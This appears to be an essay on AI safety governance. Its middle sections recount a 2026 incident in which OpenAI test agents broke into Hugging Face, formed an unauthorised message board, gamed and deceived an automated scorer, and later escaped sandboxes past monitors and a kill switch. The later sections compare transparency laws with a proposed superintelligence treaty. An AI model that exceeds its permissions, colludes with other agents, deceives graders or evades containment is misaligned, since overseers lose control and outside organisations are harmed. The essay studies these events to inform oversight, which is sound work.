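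The case for restricting a particular model weakens as other models catch up. Once an equally capable open model exists, the restriction prevents almost no harm, while honest customers still face refusals and delays. When a developer first restricts a model, it could therefore state publicly which findings would lead it to lift the limits.

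## Learning from failure: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Developers who restrict a model and later lift the limits are learning by trial and error, and much of the case for incremental measures depends on this. Even if nobody can say in advance how to make AI safe, developers may find out by making mistakes and correcting them. OpenAI made a large mistake in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

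### The case for small steps

Karl Popper defended "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that every reform has consequences nobody wanted or foresaw, so reformers should change one institution at a time, compare the results with what they expected, and adjust. People who rebuild a whole society at once can't tell which change caused a problem. They also tend to silence complaints, and so miss signs that something is wrong.

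The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that good officials already work this way. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he described them as comparing a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. They have seen what similar steps did, so they don't have to predict more than anyone can know, and they can correct an error before taking the next step. They also don't have to agree on ultimate aims, since people with different aims can support the same policy.

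Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and if the problem and the means of dealing with it don't change much. AI meets none of these conditions well. Few people are satisfied with present safety practice, each generation of models changes the problem, and a monitoring tool that works on one generation may fail on the next.

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, notice it, trace it to a cause and act on what they find. Barrett wants institutions that get better at improving, and these depend on the same conditions.

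These conditions interact. Suppose a flaw keeps causing failures until someone fixes it. Each failure has a probability *k* of being irreversible. After any other failure, people fix the flaw with probability *f*, the chance that they notice the failure, find its cause and act. The probability that an irreversible failure comes before the fix is

*k* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*f*).

If people find the cause of 80% of the failures they notice, and act on 80% of the causes they find, the results are:

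| | 1% of failures are irreversible | 10% are irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People notice 80% of failures | 1.9% | 17.8% |
| People notice 20% of failures | 7.3% | 46.5% |

Overlooking failures raises the danger even if no single failure becomes worse, because the flaw gets more chances to cause an irreversible one.

### Bumpers, nines and Wentworth's objection

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, set out an approach to AI similar to Lindblom's. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time, but expects developers to "muddle through" by catching misaligned models and fixing them. He compares the checks to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The checks include audits of a model's internal workings, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. When a check finds a warning sign, the developer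 looks for the cause, rewinds training to an earlier point and tries again.

Bowman wouldn't rely on any one check, but he thinks half a dozen good ones could catch dangerous misalignment in systems about as capable as human experts. He accepts that repeated attempts can undermine the checks by selecting for models that evade them. A pass that follows many failures is therefore weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned model has a 1% chance of passing every check and an aligned one always passes. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has only a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the developer will need about 50 attempts to get a pass, and the model that passes is as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

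Bowman expects the plan's assumptions to start failing once systems reason much better than people, because alignment may become harder and the systems may get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika made a related case in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for improving reliability step by step rather than seeking zero risk. Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. The number of nines needed depends on how often people use the system. If a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. One more nine lowers this to 18%, and another to 2%.

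In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to relying on iteration. He argued that if developers can see a problem and try again, they will probably fix it. An AI catastrophe would therefore most likely come from a problem that was hidden or that nobody got a second chance to fix. He concluded that people who want to prevent catastrophe should mostly work on those cases.

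Iteration is still useful, because a company that stopped correcting visible faults would create new dangers, but the argument suggests that extra effort may achieve more elsewhere. However, the argument depends on companies generally fixing the problems they can see, and the events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that they do.

### The breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report, both published on 26 August.

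| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the service and restarts its cybersecurity tests |
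| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

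The attack gained the agents nothing. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's automated scorer didn't check how they had obtained them. But the agents believed that it would. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents saw what was happening and refused to join in. One agent recognised that attacking a real company was outside its task and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted an unauthorised "GO" message.

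### The response up to December

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models but not of the agents in this test. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also isolated its test systems more strictly and began rewarding models in training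 for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

Other companies, including Google and Meta, had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and in November it delayed its next training run.

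On 20 September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to escape a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and reached an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that the upgrades made after July "proved insufficient". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced this pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The company said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

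Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman presented this as ordinary business, but in November OpenAI listed the decision as one of the ways it was slowing down to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During training, its frontier models now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI had also set teams of its own agents to look for ways to reach the internet. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said they had found no route that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But OpenAI had kept connections to some services for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws giving limited internet access in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.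 OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws. It has made this kind of testing part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may go ahead.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops a model's work within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that another model watches the one in training and can order a stop itself. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to frontier research models until it works again.

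OpenAI also gave four outside organisations deep access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. By the start of December, the UK's AI Security Institute had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses had slowed OpenAI's development of new models but not stopped it.

### Who noticed, and when

No one died in the breach, and OpenAI says it did not affect customer data. The limited harm was partly luck. The agents had administrator control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and later of a research cluster at OpenAI, but they were aiming for a better test score. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more damage.

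OpenAI was slow to understand what it was seeing. It took about eight weeks from the first signs in late May to link its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July concerned its internal systems, which the agents had by then turned back to attack.

In June, OpenAI staff had correctly linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and the agents' improvised message board, and decided the test could continue. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the board was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident. Even if the estimate is right, the June decision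 shows that an alert is useful only if the person who receives it understands the danger and is willing to stop the work.

Some OpenAI staff saw this failure for weeks and it still went unfixed, which is a problem for Wentworth's assumption that people fix the failures they can see. The company has since written clearer rules on when to report a concern and who may stop a run, which took little effort and needed no theory of alignment. Such rules could have prevented the breach, so useful work remains on failures that aren't hidden.

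Outsiders have even less evidence. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German website for programmers, in the spring and used it as a forum, but that this became known only in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these incidents had gone unnoticed for months until the July breach led OpenAI to search old records.

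California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem and that it has been open about its own. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

The METR and Redwood investigation doesn't show how well OpenAI handled the early signs, because OpenAI limited it mainly to what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. That left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say that any redaction important to their conclusions is noted in it. The public account of why staff let the test continue in June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

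### Did the fixes work?

OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, refusing to give up on hopeless tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. Its training records showed that the more serious kinds of cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during training. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. This is a better diagnosis than developers usually have. Similar incidents at other companies suggest that the causes are not limited to one badly configured service.

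It is harder to know which remedy helps. OpenAI changed its isolation, monitoring, training and emergency procedures within a few months, as any responsible company would after such a breach. Popper's reformer would have changed one thing at a time to see the effect of each. A company can rarely wait that long after an emergency, so it may become safer without learning exactly which changes helped.

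OpenAI did test one remedy separately. When it gave models the instructions and software it uses with customers, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold, which adds two nines of reliability. That may still not be enough. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them, and a hundredfold reduction would leave 12. One agent started the board, and the others found it. Counting each agent's failures separately understates the danger when one agent's discovery can help all the rest.

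The changes made after July did not prevent another escape in September, but OpenAI handled it much better. According to The Insider, the company's monitor caught the incident. The model had gained only limited access, and OpenAI paused training. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. Control Room, announced seven weeks later, addresses that weakness. Popper and Bowman would want learning to work this way, with each failure exposing a particular fault that someone then repairs.

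It is too early to say whether the October changes worked. The July and September escapes were about ten weeks apart. If escapes continued at that average rate, there would be about a 41% chance (e^(−0.9)) of nine weeks passing without one, so such a gap would be weak evidence of safety. An earlier review by METR and Redwood had also found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

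### Failures that hide or can't be undone

Investigators could reconstruct the breach because the agents wrote down what they were doing, often in plain language. But in about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent at some point tried to deceive by making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These deceptions were minor and aimed at the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

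An agent that wanted to mislead people would start with the same techniques. It might also keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra already controls better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that models don't learn to leave out the incriminating parts. The precaution is sensible, but the events of July don't test whether it works, because those agents were mostly candid.

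This record includes only incidents that somebody found. A more careful system that hid its activity would be missing from the count of 80 or 100 cases. Investigators could explain the known failures, but that is no evidence of how many others there were.

Developers can study this problem without waiting for a real case. Bowman suggests that one team build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all the checks. If the model gets through, the checks need work. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of safety. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will look at whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

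Practice helps less with failures that nobody can reverse. In July, OpenAI could end the attack by shutting down the tests, deleting 22 accounts the agents had created and rebuilding the affected systems. If the agents had copied themselves to computers that OpenAI didn't control, these steps would not have been enough. A developer can learn safely from a system that could do this only if an escape is very unlikely, and the developer has to judge how likely it is before the first trial.

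Training without the internet helps keep trials survivable for now, but the models will eventually need internet access to do the work customers pay for. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction in training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would look like.

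## Transparency laws compared with proposals to halt development

OpenAI will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to put models in training back on the live internet. Governments could take some of these decisions away from companies, and by 2026 campaigners were asking them to do so in two ways. Some wanted laws that make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Others wanted an international agreement banning superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

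### Two California bills

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Both bills defined the most advanced models mainly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

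| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training starts, and follow it | Publish it, and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully before training starts | No duty |
| Release | Test the model first, and hold it back if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
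| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first harmful violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| State body | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing Office of Emergency Services |

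The two bills overlap a good deal. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, points out that most of the safeguards in SB 1047 amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. The important difference, shown in the row on release, is that SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a sufficiently dangerous model. Under SB 53, a developer may release any model, however dangerous, if it publishes the required documents, follows its own plan and doesn't mislead anyone about the risk. Like Anthropic's original policy, and unlike SB 53, SB 1047 contained an absolute threshold, though a vague one.

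In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller ones might be just as dangerous and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", as The Hill reports. He also thought its "stringent" requirements could burden California's leading AI companies, according to Michigan Public (2024). But SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, so the objection about size can't explain why he signed it after vetoing SB 1047.

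The light burden SB 53 placed on developers explains more of why it passed. By 2025 the leading developers had already published safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and SB 53 mostly required them to keep doing so. This fits Karnofsky's observation that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Newsom also had political cover because SB 53 adopted key parts of a report by a California expert working group, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that Congress had just failed to stop states from regulating AI.

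The features that made SB 53 easy to pass also limit what it can do. Its maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer falls under its heaviest duties. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. If nobody is hurt, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might not qualify. Mowshowitz writes in his review of Amodei's second essay that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its scaling policy alongside it. A company can therefore use one document to satisfy the state and another to guide its decisions.

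SB 53 does give the state information about models that companies use only internally, which outsiders previously knew almost nothing about. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must send the Office of Emergency Services catastrophic risk assessments that cover these models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

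### What followed SB 53

In June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring most of the text into line with California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is still a little stricter than SB 53 because it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

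A small reform may have weakened a larger one here. With California's SB 53 to copy, Hochul could sign a safety law without accepting the strictest clause of New York's original bill. But without SB 53, she might have vetoed the whole bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Other measures would add checks on what developers publish. SB 315 in Illinois calls for annual audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped between its two bills. California's SB 813 proposed that state-approved independent bodies certify AI systems, and its AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

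The model failed in other states. Utah's HB 286, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had nearly the same thresholds and duties as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back. Colorado retreated from the broad AI law it passed in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices.

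Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts several federal attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December an executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law overriding the states.

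Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, in July. That version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed allowing stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

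The industry argues for one national rule because companies can't easily follow fifty different ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of a technology trade group said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. That is a reason for common forms and definitions, but a much weaker reason to stop states from requiring more, since a state can ask for an extra audit without contradicting anyone else's rules. In response to the idea of a temporary freeze, Fiefia said that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

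If the national law is a floor, any state can tighten the rules, but if it is a ceiling, tightening them takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, which is 31 and 11 short of two-thirds. The 1963 test ban stalled partly because the countries with the most to lose could block every change to it, and a federal ceiling would create a similar problem.

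President Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The third layer goes beyond SB 53, which requires no outside auditor. But the accord has no legal force, appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

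### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that no amount of policing would make it safe to build superintelligence with present methods. Developers can't confidently explain why a model made a particular choice, and they can't adjust it by hand to give it a chosen goal. They have not managed easier tasks, such as preventing jailbreaks or stopping models from cheating on tests. MIRI expects harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares conclude in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

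Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the treaty that MIRI wants. They argue that readers don't have to share its pessimism, because even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and control its executive council. The treaty has limits on training, chips and research:

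- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers could not work on methods that lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

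The treaty would limit the computing used to train a model to a hundredth of the amount at which SB 53 begins to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. People could continue to use existing models.

The ban on research is the most unusual part, and arithmetic explains it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would, after a little over four years, produce what takes 10²⁶ today. After ten years the saving would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 times, and 16 chips could do the work of nearly a million. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers. (The same trend undermines SB 53, whose fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models unless legislators lower it.)

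Verification relies on few companies making advanced chips and on frontier training needing thousands of them. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and at first inspectors would need continuous physical access. They would check the research ban partly by interviewing researchers, of whom MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Coalition members would sanction a country that broke the rules, then disrupt its project by whatever other means they chose.

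Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They reply that the risk of abuse is worse on the present course, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could put unrivalled power in the hands of one to ten people. This reply should persuade people who think alignment will probably succeed, but it fits less well with MIRI's own view that the company would fail to align the superintelligence and nobody would control it.

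Many people support a ban without endorsing a particular treaty. A statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It did not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a middle course between transparency laws and a halt. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because the Hugging Face breach showed what a badly aligned swarm could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars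 in damage.

He used "pacing the frontier" to mean that training continues but companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders confirm that they have. He asked for three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

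In November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Only the requirement for risk assessments resembles SB 53. The speed limits would restrict what a company may build, which no American law did at the time.

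Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also reports that the new evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and building it safely is possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. MIRI's treaty would halt development in China too. If China is Amodei's main worry, he should support the treaty as long as governments could verify compliance. If he would still refuse, his case depends on the claim that careful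 companies can make AI safe.

Like Karnofsky, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early for researchers to learn much from it, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against an early pause, but not against a halt in 2026. MIRI's treaty leaves existing models available for study, which he describes as "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

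Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the September essay, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Trump refused to slow down, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had asked for much less than a halt, yet he met resistance in the two countries whose support a halt would need most. Later that month, though, the White House agreed to an incident hotline with China.

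### What each side still has to explain

Supporters of transparency laws can't say how publishing safety plans would end the danger. Amodei, whose company has long campaigned for such measures, wrote in a June 2026 essay that the policy steps taken so far "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

Supporters of transparency laws can best answer that a law is useful even if stricter ones must follow. Incident reports give legislators evidence, audits create a profession of people who know how to check AI companies, and tightening an existing duty is easier than creating a new one. The Montreal Protocol grew in this way. The FRONTIER Act's new audits for recursive self-improvement suggest that AI law could too, although SB 53 may not deserve much of the credit. The FRONTIER Act changed after a summer of incidents and an election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects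 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in that election. The answer also assumes that there is time for several more laws. If alignment is very difficult and superintelligence is close, a report filed within 15 days of the decisive failure will come too late to help.

Advocates of a halt have to explain how governments would come to adopt it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, but believe it would if leaders understood the risk. The AI companies' record makes this doubtful. Altman and Musk have both called AI a threat to humanity's existence and kept building it, and Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would continue without him. National leaders could reason the same way. MIRI's better argument is that verification would let each side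 stop without trusting the other, and that governments can approach the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. But MIRI's own estimates suggest that the middle stages are weak. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up within perhaps two years if the United States and China both stopped.

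Enforcement looks harder after 2026 than the draft suggests. Lau and colleagues describe how Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was accused of helping supply restricted chips to China, and how American officials investigated it for months before the government blacklisted it in November. The government couldn't easily track chips it was already trying to control. MIRI could fairly reply that chips are easier to find when China also wants inspections and no company profits from ignoring violations.

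Delay may be a greater problem. Scher and colleagues wrote that governments need to halt development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could substantially automate AI research. Otherwise they would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and the growing use of AI to build AI suggest that such systems may be close. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore need the more invasive controls that MIRI hoped to avoid.

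The treaty's conditions for lifting the ban include an alignment field with a years-long record of success and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. These come close to an account of full alignment. Governments could begin a halt without one, because inspectors can count chips without knowing a model's aims, but they would need one to end the halt safely, and they would have to trust methods that researchers had tested only on weaker systems. MIRI's best answer is that decades of research offer a better chance than a few years of racing, and that nobody has to settle the details now. Governments began phasing out CFCs on that basis, but they could measure how much remained, and nobody has a comparable measure for the alignment problem.

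### Comparing the expected gains

Neither side can settle the matter by pointing out what the other lacks. Comparing expected values may not settle it either, because modest changes to the estimates can reverse the result. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90%. A halt would cut it by 80 percentage points but has a 2% chance of happening, so its expected reduction is 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points. A transparency law would cut the risk by 2 points and has a 60% chance of passing, so its expected reduction is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. The halt comes out ahead with these invented figures.

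| Assumptions | Halt | Law |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The halt, if adopted, has a 50% chance of holding and then an 80% chance of ending safely | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| The same, and the law has only a 50% chance of changing what companies do | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| The original chances, but the risk starts at 50% | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The second row quantifies the questions about enforcement and exit, assuming that a failed halt does neither good nor harm. In the last row, the halt still lowers the risk to 10%, but this is now a cut of only 40 points. The law multiplies the odds of success by about 1.23, as before, but starting from an even chance, this raises the probability of success by 5.1 points instead of 2. So even among people who agree about politics, those who think catastrophe is nearly certain will tend to favour the halt, while those who think the odds are even will tend to favour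 the law.

Campaigners also need to know how much their own work changes each proposal's chances. With the original figures, each percentage point added to the halt's chances reduces risk by 0.8 points, and each one added to the law's reduces it by 0.02. Working on the law therefore does more good only if it raises the law's chances by more than 40 times as much as the same effort would raise the halt's. For example, raising the law's chances from 60% to 65% would reduce risk by 0.1 points, slightly more than the 0.08 points from raising the halt's from 2% to 2.1%.

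Nobody has to choose only one, unless the campaigns interfere with each other. Let *h* be the chance of a halt when people also campaign for the law, and suppose that a successful halt would leave the law nothing to add. The two together are then worth

80*h* + 1.2(1 − *h*) = 1.2 + 78.8*h*.

If *h* stays at 2%, the total is about 2.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the halt alone. The campaign for the law remains worthwhile unless it lowers *h* below about 0.5%. If *h* would otherwise be 5%, the campaign does net harm once it lowers *h* below about 3.6%. If the campaign instead raises *h* from 2% to 3%, it adds nearly 0.8 points on top of the law's direct effect.

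The evidence doesn't show which way *h* would move. Survey experiments have found that a small measure sometimes reduces support for a large one and sometimes doesn't, and New York's experience is consistent with either result. The content of a law probably matters more than its size. A federal ceiling could satisfy public concern with weak rules and then prevent states from improving them. Rules for tracking chips would directly help a halt, because MIRI's treaty can't work until governments can find the chips. After the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, and Congress was considering chip security rules for the year-end defence bill. Most supporters of such rules want to keep chips from China, but the rules would make a halt easier to enforce even if their supporters don't favour one.
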